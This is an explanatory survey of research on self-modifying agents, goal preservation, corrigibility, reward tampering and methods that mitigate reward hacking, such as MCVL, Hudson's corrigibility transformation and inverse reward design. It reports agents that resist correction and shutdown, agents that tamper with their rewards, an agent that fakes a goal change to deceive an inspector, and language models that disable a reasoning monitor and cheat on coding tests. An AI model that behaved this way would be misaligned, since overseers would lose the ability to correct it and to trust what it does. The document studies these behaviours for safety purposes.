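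By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that make the same moves in every situation and differ only in one modification to the agent. A modification could affect the value by changing what the agent observes, how it scores what it observes, or how it acts later. But modification independence excludes changes to observations, the agent scores everything by its present function, and its calculation ignores changes in how it will act. The agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid either typing the command or damaging its own circuits.

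Theorem 16 concerns realistic agents. If such an agent's first policy is the best possible by the realistic calculation, then at every later step the agent actually reaches, its current policy will choose an action as good, by the original utility function, as the one its first policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction over time steps. If today's policy is still optimal by the original utility function, it will not install a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so it would expect strictly less utility from such a successor than from the original policy. The successor must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor.

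The theorem allows some changes. In the chess example, the realistic agent is indifferent to any modification that leaves its later win rate at 60%, because 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 is 6 again. It could, for example, switch to a program that finds the same moves in less time. A penalty for self-modification in the utility function would discourage such improvements, and Theorem 16 shows that the penalty is unnecessary. However, the guarantee doesn't cover positions that the agent never reaches, where a later policy may be terrible.

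### From the Gödel machine to the 2016 paper

The idea that an agent would judge new goals by its old ones was already familiar. Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed a self-improving program, the Gödel machine, that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine may rewrite even its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful "according to the present utility function". A Gödel machine that played chess to win could not prove that the command would help it win.

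Steve Omohundro argued for something similar in 2008, without mathematics. He reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent system would want its future self to work towards the same goal, because that makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This argument for goal preservation is now part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

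Hibbard proved a formal version of the argument. His agent's policy returns an action and a successor policy, and it replaces itself only if the successor is strictly better. The best such policy always chooses itself as its successor. A strictly better successor would have to do better after at least one observation, but the best policy already makes the best choice after every observation.

Hibbard's proposition relies on the condition that an agent changes its utility function only when doing so is a strict improvement. The ignorant chess agent values both options at 6, so under this condition it would leave its utility function alone, even though it has no idea what the command would do to its play. Everitt and colleagues point out that the proposition therefore holds for ignorant agents too, and that it establishes only that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 covers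 every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties, which makes it more useful to a designer who wants to know that nothing can go wrong.

Hibbard also explains why the argument doesn't stop an agent from improving its beliefs. An agent has to compare its beliefs with what it has already observed, because it can't use its present beliefs to look ahead and discover that others would predict better. It has no such observations against which to check its utility function. However many games the chess agent plays, it can't learn from them that it was wrong to count wins, though it can learn that it was wrong about an opening. The maze agent faced the same limit when its designer mistyped the 3.

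### What a realistic agent does with a flawed goal

A realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with. Everitt and colleagues assume for their theorems that this function captures what the designers want, and they warn of several problems if it doesn't, or if the designers want the agent to keep learning.

The chess agent's utility function scores the reward the agent receives. If the agent could alter the chess program so that every game returned a reward of 1, that future would be worth 10 by its present utility function, and a realistic agent would choose it. Theorem 16 covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that the function scores. An agent can therefore decline to change its utility function and still engage in reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that computes or delivers the reward.

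Hibbard's main proposal for dealing with this problem is to define utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one of his examples, the agent has to guess the next value of an on–off variable that may change at random every fourth step. While it watches the variable, it can guess right 87.5% of the time. If it fed itself false observations, it would lose track of the variable and guess right only half the time, so it leaves its observations alone. Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by ceasing to observe.

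The realistic agent is also hard to correct. Suppose the designer realises that the utility function should also reward good sportsmanship, and tries to replace it. The agent will resist if the replacement would lead to fewer wins. Researchers call an agent corrigible if, among other things, it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The realistic agent does not meet this standard, because the same trait makes it resist both the harmful command and its designer.

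How far this worry extends to real systems depends on what other goals they have. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the related argument that AI agents will resist shutdown because survival helps with almost any goal. But survival could help with one of an agent's goals while conflicting with others, such as respect for human preferences. The argument therefore needs further premises about what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them. An informal argument for goal preservation has the same gap. Theorem 16 avoids this gap because the utility function already combines everything the agent cares about. To do so, however, the theorem has to exclude some things an agent might care about.

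Thorstad illustrates how a corrigible agent might behave with the example of a dog that wants to eat something it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked. An agent could similarly prefer to keep its utility function in general, but prefer to change it when its designer asks. Its utility function would then have to score the modification itself, which modification independence rules out. Theorem 16 therefore shows that an agent whose utility function scores only moves and observations won't be corrigible when a correction would lower its score. It doesn't show that corrigible agents are impossible.

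Value learning has a similar problem. Some designers would like an agent to start with a rough utility function and improve it as it learns more about what people want. If learning replaces the old function with a new one, a realistic agent will try to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the change by its current function. The problem doesn't arise in the same way if learning changes only the agent's estimate of a fixed intended reward.

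The realistic agent may also remove its own exploration. Suppose the chess agent tries an unfamiliar opening in one game out of ten and expects to win only 10% of those games. Its overall win rate is then 55%, and the expected value of continuing to explore is 5.5. If it stops exploring from the next game onwards, the expected value is 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.95. It will therefore stop unless it thinks it might learn something from the unfamiliar openings. After that, like the greedy agent in the corridor, it will never find out if one of those openings would have raised its win rate to 80%.

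A realistic agent would keep any exploration that looks worthwhile given its current beliefs. But ε-greedy choice and Thompson sampling also make it try actions that don't look worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues note that these methods typically lower the agent's expected utility, which gives it a reason to remove them.

Exploration also makes the command more dangerous. The theorems assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to type the command to find out what it does. By the time it evaluated the result, it would be using the new utility function, which would rate the result as perfect. An agent that sometimes types random strings may enter the command by accident. To be safe, the agent has to predict the command's effect before first trying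 it. This is why gridworld tests of current-utility evaluation examine how agents learn as well as how they score the future.

### The timing problem

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that scores every future by its present utility function. Does being rational require an agent to do that? Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it doesn't. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. Supporters of the instrumental convergence thesis rely only on means-rationality, because they want the thesis to hold for agents with almost any final goal. (Whether reasons could lead an intelligent agent to give up a final goal is a separate question.)

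On this view, an agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has. An agent that abandons its goal never fails in this way, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has the goal afterward. Southan, Ward and Semler claim only that such an agent makes no mistake about means. They don't predict that agents will abandon their goals, and Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

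The argument resembles a familiar view of instrumental coherence. Someone who intends to pass a test, believes that passing requires studying, and doesn't intend to study is incoherent. On the wide-scope view, she can become coherent by deciding to study, giving up on the test, or ceasing to believe that she needs to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes the objection that these three options don't seem equally rational. Dropping the belief seems worse than giving up on the test or deciding to study. If some ways of becoming coherent are worse than others, an agent that drops its goal might still be making a mistake, even though its new state of mind is coherent.

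In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and leave the wall unfinished. According to the timing argument, she can leave the button alone without being irrational at any point. The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing the button.

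Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this objection. They hold that means-rationality lets agents set themselves up to fail at a goal, provided they will no longer have the goal when they fail. The critic replies that Marian's mistake is to skip a necessary step, and that she makes it while she still has the goal. The critic seems right if Marian's goal is that the wall should be blue on the second day, because that goal doesn't depend on what she will want by then. Southan uses a thinner notion of a goal, an end that an agent intends to bring about, and the agent need not care about the outcome in the way that people care about theirs.

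Another commenter expressed the disagreement as two things that an agent might maximise:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)] or E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is what the agent values when it decides, and Vₜ is what it will value at time t. An agent that maximises the sum with V₀ has a reason to keep its values, like the realistic chess agent. An agent that maximises the sum with Vₜ would prefer values that are very easy to satisfy, like the hedonistic one. A third participant suggested that the timing argument was basically Theorem 14. Southan disagreed, because the argument isn't about hedonistic agents and doesn't claim that any agent will modify itself. An agent could foresee that its present goal will fail and treat the failure as irrelevant because it will no longer have that goal.

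This position is hard to turn into a rule for making decisions, as the chess agent shows. Suppose lost games stop counting as failures once the agent no longer wants to win. It will then fail in 40% of its games if it keeps its goal, but will never fail again if it drops the goal. An agent that tried to minimise such failures would therefore type the command, much as the hedonistic agent does. Southan can reply that nothing obliges an agent to minimise them, and that dropping the goal is merely permissible. That reply is consistent, but it means we can't use the argument to predict what the agent will do.

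For an agent that maximises expected utility by its present function, the comparison is still 6 against 1.05, and Theorem 16 holds. The timing problem limits the theorem to agents that designers have built, or training has shaped, to score the future in that way. An agent can be good at choosing means without doing so. Southan agreed in the discussion that AI systems might plausibly have such preferences. The commenter who wrote down the two sums thought this likely, partly because people are roughly like this and current AI systems seem to be a little like it too.

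A weaker form of the convergence claim also has some support. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine what instrumental rationality favours when an agent's desires are selected at random, and found a bias towards choices that preserve those desires. This bias makes goal preservation more likely, but not required.

### When changing a goal pays

From the beginning, Omohundro allowed for exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might care directly about the form of its utility function, or might need a lot of resources to store it. The exception with the widest consequences arises when other agents can see the utility function and respond to it.

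Suppose a tournament organiser can read the chess agent's code, and will admit only agents that value good sportsmanship as well as winning. With its present utility function, the agent is barred and wins nothing more. With the new one, it plays on and wins 50% of its games. Counting from the next game, the change is worth 5 and refusing is worth 0, so a realistic agent changes its utility function. It can't get the same result by keeping its function and promising to behave, because the organiser checks the function and doesn't rely on promises. (It would do better still by faking the change, which would bring its full win rate and a value of 6. An organiser who knows this will want evidence that is hard to fake.)

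This doesn't contradict Theorem 16, which assumes that what the agent observes can't depend on its modifications. Here, the organiser's decision does depend on them. The agent still evaluates the change with its current utility function, and accepts the new function because it expects more wins by the old one's standard. The exception does refute the simpler claim that a rational agent will always keep its goals.

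Threats can give an agent a similar reason to change its goals. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers giving an AI system an additional goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal instead of its original one. This could protect people if the original goal was to satisfy human preferences, since the most effective threat against such a system might be to kill people. According to the essay, changing an agent's goals usually makes it worse at achieving the original ones, because it then optimises for the wrong thing. The added goal therefore has to interfere as little as possible with the others, and the essay cautions that getting this approach to work isn't straightforward.

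Cases like these require other agents that can affect the outcome and see at least part of the utility function. An agent much more powerful than the others would gain little from changing its utility function, but the pressure to change could be strong among many evenly matched agents. If each could gain a small advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a better ally, competition might leave very little of that goal.

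A series of changes that each look worthwhile can leave an agent worse off by its original utility function. Suppose the chess agent expects 6 discounted wins on its own. A Go-playing agent offers to share its computers with any partner that values both games equally, and together they can expect 8 wins at chess and 8 at Go. The chess agent prefers 8 chess wins to 6, so it accepts and changes its utility function. Later the two unexpectedly meet a third agent that has far more computers but will work only with agents that give up chess. It offers 20 wins at Go and none at chess. By the new function, which gives half weight to each game, the existing alliance is worth 8 and the new offer is worth 10, so the chess agent accepts again. By its original function, this outcome is worth 0, compared with 6 if it had never made a deal.

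If the agent had foreseen the third agent, it would have included the risk in its first calculation. Otherwise, it could have protected itself by choosing a new utility function under which it would reject any later change that it would have rejected under the original. The Go-playing agent would want a similar guarantee for Go, because an agent whose function counted only chess wins might later choose to drop Go.

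## A gridworld where the reward can be switched

The chess agent could replace its utility function by typing a command. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) study a similar choice in a grid world small enough to work through by hand. The reward function's settings are tiles on the floor, so the agent can change them by walking, and a user can correct them. The agent starts with the wrong reward function, so we can see which agents accept a correction as well as which resist corruption.

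### Rocks, diamonds and three tiles

The grid has five rows and five columns, with a goal area in the top right corner. It contains one diamond and two rocks, which the agent pushes by walking into them. At each step the agent receives a reward of

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each Θ is either +1 or −1. Two tiles in the bottom left corner hold these values, and stepping on a tile flips its value. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with the opposite. A third tile represents the user. Walking over it sets both values correctly.

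Suppose the agent has delivered one diamond and two rocks. With the starting values, it earns −1 + 2 = 1 at every step. With the intended values, it would earn 1 − 2 = −1, and with both values at +1 it would earn 3. The table also gives the best delivery under each setting.

| Setting | Diamond | Rock | Reward per step with everything delivered | Best delivery | Reward per step for the best delivery |
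|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | −1 | +1 | 1 | Two rocks | 2 |
| Intended | +1 | −1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 |
| Both positive | +1 | +1 | 3 | Everything | 3 |
| Both negative | −1 | −1 | −3 | Nothing | 0 |

The agent starts in the top row, with a wall to its right and the user tile directly below. The shortest route to the objects crosses the user tile, and going around that tile takes two extra moves.

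### The standard agent flips a tile

A standard agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, whatever settings produce them, so its best plan is to make both values +1 and deliver everything. Suppose 100 steps remain, and ignore the time spent pushing objects. Delivering the two rocks immediately earns 200. Spending ten steps flipping the diamond tile and then delivering all three objects earns 3 × 90 = 270. The intended reward after that delivery is −1 per step.

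This agent does change its reward function, and it can learn to do so by exploring. It steps on the tile and finds that later deliveries earn more. It then replaces one wrong function with another because the second gives more reward, not because it has learned that the first was wrong.

In an earlier version of this world, words on the floor spelled out the reward rule, and the agent could push them. The rule was correct at first, and there were more rocks than diamonds. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a standard agent quickly learned to change the rule. It earned more reward than an agent that planned with the current rule, but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

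*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes similar behaviour in a three-dimensional world where the agent is supposed to collect apples. The reward signal is the distance between two blocks along one axis. Moving a block changes this distance far more than collecting an apple does, so the standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, even though its feedback was also stored in movable objects. Tampering therefore depends on how an agent uses its feedback, as well as on whether the agent can reach that feedback.

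### Two agents that plan with the current reward function

At step k, the standard agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps t, where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ the settings at step t. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that instead maximise the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), scoring every future step by the settings at step k, when the agent is planning. This applies current-utility evaluation to a reward function. The agent must be able to evaluate its current reward function in states it has only imagined.

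If the user corrects such an agent's reward after it has delivered a rock, the agent will have an incentive to take the rock out again. Two versions of the agent differ in whether they predict such reversals.

The first version plans for its later change of goal, like the realistic chess agent. It uses its starting values to compare three futures. If it avoids all three tiles, it will deliver two rocks and earn 2 per step. If it crosses the user tile, it will later deliver only the diamond, worth −1 per step. If it flips the diamond tile, it will later deliver everything, worth 1 per step. It therefore takes two extra moves to avoid the user and keeps gathering rocks.

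The second version ignores the change, like the ignorant chess agent. It plans as if it will always act on its current settings, so it expects to earn 2 per step from the rocks whatever happens to the tiles. It has no reason to take the longer route, so it sets off for the rocks and crosses the user tile. This changes its settings at the next step, and it then makes a new plan and delivers the diamond.

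The user can correct this agent because it has the same lack of foresight that put the chess agent's goal at risk. But the correction depends partly on the grid's layout. If the user tile were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to visit it and could go on gathering rocks. If a reward tile lay on the agent's shortest route, it would step on that tile too. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

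Some ordinary learning algorithms may already behave like one version or the other. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what agents learn when something overrides their actions, such as a supervisor who stops a robot at the edge of a road. Q-learning updates its estimate for each step using the next action with the highest estimated value, even if the supervisor prevents that action. In the long run it learns the same policy it would learn without the supervisor, so it has no incentive to evade supervision. It also doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself. Sarsa, another algorithm, can use the action that actually followed, so its estimates account for interruptions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may therefore naturally ignore changes to its goal, and that some variants of Sarsa may plan for them.

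### Tracing the causes

Everitt and colleagues explain these differences with causal influence diagrams, in which each action, state, setting and reward is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence a setting only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that setting, to a reward it is maximising.

For the standard agent, the relevant chain is

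A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The first action changes the settings, and the new settings change the next reward. An agent that plans with its current function breaks this chain, because it scores later states by Θ₁, which was already in place before it acted. If it also foresees its later behaviour, a longer chain remains:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The new settings change the agent's next action and therefore the state, which the agent scores by the old settings. This chain gives the agent a reason to avoid the user. The agent that ignores the change plans as if Θ₁ will also determine its second action, so its diagram has no arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, which breaks the chain.

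An agent has no reason to influence the setting if the chain is missing, but it may also have none when the chain exists. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum everywhere gains nothing by tampering. The diagrams also describe the objective an agent is optimising, so they can't show what a trained network will do if it has learned a different goal, as the litter robots did.

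### Three assumptions and how they fail

The results for the two agents depend on some arrows being absent. The 2016 theorems grouped these requirements as "modification independence", and the 2021 paper separates them into three assumptions.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The tournament organiser who inspected the chess agent's code broke this assumption. Suppose that in the gridworld the rocks are too heavy for the agent to move alone, and a second robot helps only agents whose diamond tile reads +1. This would also break the assumption, and both versions of the agent would have a reason to flip the tile, because they would earn nothing without help.

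The reward function must be *uninformative* about how the world works. Otherwise an agent might change it to learn about the world. For instance, if the user rushes to reset a flipped tile only when the path to the rocks is clear, the agent can flip the tile to find out about the path. This matters only to the agent that plans for its later change of goal. The other agent plans on the assumption that it won't observe later settings, so it sees no use for the information.

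The reward function must also be *state-based*, meaning that the reward at each step depends on the rocks and diamonds and not on the settings at that step. If the starting function also gave 5 points whenever the rock tile read −1, both versions would have a reason to flip the tile, since their current function would reward the change directly.

A designer might deliberately break the third assumption by rewarding the agent for accepting corrections. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), an agent rewarded for shutting down on request goes back to trigger requests it would not otherwise have received. An agent penalised for refusing first presses a button that stops the requests.

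### A learner that checks each experience

The agents in the 2021 paper can look up their reward function and predict what each tile does. An agent that learns by trial and error usually can't do either, so, like the chess agent, it has to try a harmful change to find out what the change does.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) offers a practical way round this problem. Its method, MCVL, lets the agent explore but checks each surprising experience before the agent learns from it. MCVL works with learners that store past experiences (each a state, an action, the reward and the next state) and train on random samples of them.

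The agent also trains a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for each state and action. Together with its value estimates, this model serves as the agent's current utility function. For each new experience, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two are close, it stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent's networks. One trains on the existing store, and the other trains for equally long on the same store plus the new experience.
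3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states, in a simulator or a learned model of the world, and scores them with the agent's current estimates.
4. It stores the experience if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the one trained without it. Otherwise, it discards the experience and resets the environment.

To score a run of n steps, the method adds the predicted rewards and an estimate of what comes afterwards:

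Ĝ = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̂

Each r̂ is a reward predicted by the current model, and Q̂ is the agent's current estimate of the return from the final state and action. The method averages this score over several runs. It freezes the model and the estimates while scoring, so the new experience can't influence its own evaluation.

Opryshko and colleagues use a different rocks-and-diamonds world, in which the agent starts with the right reward. Each step with a diamond in the goal area gives +1, and each step with a rock there gives −1. A switch changes the observed reward for rocks to +10, but the intended reward stays the same. Suppose the agent flips the switch, pushes a rock into the goal area and receives 10 where its model predicted −1. A policy trained with this experience learns to deliver rocks, while one trained without it continues to deliver diamonds. The current model predicts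 −1 per step for the rock policy and +1 for the diamond policy, so the agent discards the experience.

The training in the second step has to be long enough to change the policy much. In a variant that compared the policy before and after a single update, the agent did not reliably avoid hacking, because one update hardly changes the policy. By the time many small updates had made the hack attractive to the agent, the value estimates and the reward model already scored it highly.

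### What the guarantee covers

The method's guarantee depends on how well the agent's scores match the intended reward. Let J*(π) be the return of a policy π under the intended reward, and Ĵ(π) its score under the current estimates. If the two differ by at most ε for both copies, the method rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε compared with training without it, and never rejects one that would raise that return by more than 2ε.

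For example, suppose the copy trained without the experience has an intended return of 50, the copy trained with it has 40, and ε is 3. The first must score at least 47 and the second at most 43, so the method rejects the experience. If the second copy's intended return were 46, it could score 49 while the first scored 47. The method would then accept an experience that lowers the intended return by 4, which is within the limit of 6.

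Opryshko and colleagues also bound ε in terms of the error in the reward model, ε_R, and in the value estimates, ε_Q:

ε ≤ ε_R · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · ε_Q

This bound holds if the runs follow the true dynamics and there are enough of them to average out chance. For most of the gridworlds, γ is 0.95 and n is 30, so ε is at most about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. An error of 0.1 in each predicted reward could distort the score by about 1.6. In practice, some of the error cancels because the same estimates score both copies.

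The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so small losses could still add up over many decisions. It also assumes that the agent's estimates are already close to the intended reward, which Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge they can't ensure in general.

### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each task, the agent can earn observed reward in a way the designer doesn't want.

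| Task | Intended behaviour | Flaw in the observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A square gives +5, but repeatedly using it moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment square | The penalty applies only when a supervisor is present, about half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato |
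| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds and not rocks | A switch changes the reward for rocks to +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Keeping the tip in a small region for 15 steps gives +50 |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot run forward | A faulty sensor gives a bonus for hitting the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | A faulty sensor gives a bonus for running with the front very low |

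They compared MCVL with three baselines: the same learner without the check, an "Oracle" trained on the intended reward, and a frozen policy that stopped learning before it encountered the flaw. Each ran with ten random seeds. The unchecked learners exploited the flaws, and their performance on the intended tasks suffered. MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle in all seven tasks, although it had no access to the intended reward. The frozen policy did much worse in the robot tasks, so MCVL must have kept learning useful things while rejecting the hacks.

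MCVL doesn't reject every unexpected reward. In another version of Box Moving, the agent can collect the +5 without interfering with the box. MCVL accepted all of these experiences and learned the best policy. A simpler rule that discarded every experience with a surprising reward lost useful information and failed to reach the best performance in Box Moving.

This lets an agent revise its estimate of the reward through exploration, but only in a limited way. The agent can learn about a new source of reward as long as the resulting behaviour doesn't score lower under its current estimate.

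Researchers often try to prevent hacking by penalising a policy for straying from a known safe policy. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether any strength of penalty could favour the Oracle's policy over both the hacking policy and the frozen one. They found none for any of the ten seeds in Rocks and Diamonds, because a penalty strong enough to stop the hack would also have prevented the improvement.

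The researchers also tested a simpler agent. They removed the check, froze the reward model after its initial training, and let the agent learn only from the rewards the model predicted. Surprisingly, this agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks, including Rocks and Diamonds. In those tasks, the initial reward model was already good enough, and the agent mainly needed to stop updating it.

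The check clearly helped in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten seeds without it performed worse than the worst Oracle seed. The frozen model also did badly in Tomato Watering, but that comparison is unfair because MCVL had the extra advantage of a world model that tracked the real tomatoes regardless of the bucket.

### Clean starting data and computing time

MCVL needs some experience without hacking before it starts checking. If hacking is already in the data, the agent can't tell a flaw in the reward from progress on the task. Opryshko and colleagues built safe versions of the gridworlds, without the flaws, and trained the agents there first. For the robot tasks, they used random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the bonuses. In Box Moving, 300 steps of safe training were enough for the agent to avoid the hack on every seed. With no safe training, MCVL did no better than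 the unchecked learner.

The safe data must also resemble the later task. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten made the method less consistent at detecting hacks, even though it changed only what the agent saw. To build a safe version of a task, a designer must also know at least roughly where the hack is. Random data avoids this requirement only when the hack is hard to find by chance.

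The checks take a lot of computing time. In Ant and HalfCheetah, each check involves 20,000 training updates and 200,000 steps of simulated movement. The agent runs a check only when a reward is unexpected, so total training time was 1.8 times as long in Reacher, 3 times as long in Ant and 4.2 times as long in HalfCheetah.

Most experiments also used the environment's true dynamics to score the copies. A learned model worked just as well in Box Moving, but the researchers did not test one in the other tasks. Resetting the environment after each rejection is easy in a simulator but may be impossible for a real robot.

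### Would the filter reject a justified correction?

None of the seven tasks includes a user who corrects a mistaken reward. But we can work out what MCVL would probably do in the 2021 version of the grid, where the agent starts with the wrong values.

Suppose its reward model has learned that rocks give +1 and diamonds −1. With a discount rate of 0.95, a steady reward of x per step is worth 20x, so the agent values delivering two rocks at 40 and delivering only the diamond at −20. It crosses the user tile, delivers the diamond and receives +1 instead of the predicted −1, which triggers a check. If the copy trained with this experience learns to deliver the diamond, it scores −20. The other copy keeps delivering rocks and scores 40, so the agent discards the experience.

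The filter would reject this correction, as it rejected the +10 for rocks, because the new reward leads to behaviour that scores lower under the current estimate. MCVL doesn't control how the agent explores, so the agent would still cross the user tile as often as its ordinary exploration took it there, but it would discard what it experienced afterwards.

The guarantee doesn't help here. By the intended reward, delivering two rocks is worth −40 and delivering only the diamond is worth 20, so the correction would improve the return by 60. But the agent's score for the rocks is wrong by 80, so the guarantee protects only improvements of more than 160. Opryshko and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated starting estimates "can entrench bad preferences".

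A user could try to make the correction in steps too small to trigger a check, so that the reward model adjusted to each one. A hack that changed the reward in equally small steps would also avoid the check.

Hudson instead proposes an agent that accepts corrections arriving through a designated channel. In Hudson's example, an agent heads for a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. Suppose going directly and refusing any request is worth 10, pressing a button that blocks requests is worth 8 because of the detour, and going directly and accepting requests is worth 5. An ordinary agent refuses, and if it can't refuse, it presses the button.

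For each action, Hudson's agent instead receives the value the action would have if the agent refused all requests, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. Going directly and accepting now earns 10 + δ, and pressing the button earns at most 8 + δ, so the agent goes directly to the target and shuts down if asked. It receives this reward when it chooses the action and counts no later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal. *MONA* (2025) also removes an agent's incentive to control later rewards by making it short-sighted, and relies on an overseer's approval to account for long-term consequences. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

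In Hudson's first gridworld experiment, agents trained with this reward usually behaved as intended, while agents trained with the alternatives almost never did. In the second, an agent picked fruit and received a correction if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. Giving agents large rewards for accepting corrections worked nearly as well overall as Hudson's method, but these agents often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went looking for corrections.

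Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in their prompts. The models had to pass impossible coding tests while a monitor checked their reasoning for signs of cheating and could shut them down. The share of attempts in which they disabled the monitor fell from 73% to 1%, but they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, so accepting correction did not make them pursue a better goal.

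Hudson's agent also accepts a mistaken or malicious update as readily as a justified one if it comes through the designated channel. Hudson therefore recommends deciding carefully who may use the channel and which updates they may send.

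## Agents that treat the stated reward as evidence and ask

Hudson's agent doesn't distinguish good corrections from bad ones. To tell them apart, an agent needs some idea of what its designers were trying to achieve. It can treat the reward function they wrote as evidence of the reward they intended. Corrections from the user and answers to the agent's questions are then further evidence, so the agent has a reason to seek both.

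### A robot that has never seen lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer called Alice who builds a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that rewards short routes and driving on dirt rather than grass. If the robot then comes across lava, it may drive in if it follows the function literally, because the function has no penalty for lava.

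The places Alice had in mind contained no lava, so a penalty for lava would not have changed the agent's behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Inverse reward design makes this reasoning precise. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to behaviour that is good by their own true standards in the environment they had in mind.

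Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w the weights she might really want, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The chance that she would write w̃ if she wanted w is

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average count of each feature when a robot follows w̃ in M̃, so w·φ̃ is how well that robot does by Alice's true standards. The number β expresses how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about what she wants:

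P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief about the weights before it sees the reward function. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the reward functions Alice could have written, so that weights aren't judged more probable just because they give every behaviour a high reward.

Since M̃ has no lava, the lava count is zero whatever function Alice writes. The lava weight is multiplied by zero in the exponential and in every term of Z(w), so it has no effect. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the robot learns about grass from Alice's function but nothing about lava.

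A robot that is unsure of the lava weight but maximises expected reward acts as if the weight were equal to its average, so it drives into the lava if that average is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of plausible weights and score each step by the least favourable one. If the sampled lava weights are −5, 0 and 5, a step on lava scores −5 and the robot goes round.

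They tested this in a gridworld whose training maps had only dirt and grass around the target, while 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. In a harder version, it had 50 raw sensor readings for each square instead of a lava detector, and it still usually avoided the lava. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The cautious robot had to make a harder inference, because the reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

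This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a robot has to serve either tea or coffee, and thinks it equally likely that the user wants each. Serving the right drink is worth +1 and serving the wrong one −1. If the robot acts at once, it can expect

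0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

Asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time. If the answer is reliable, the robot then serves the right drink, which is worth 1, so asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

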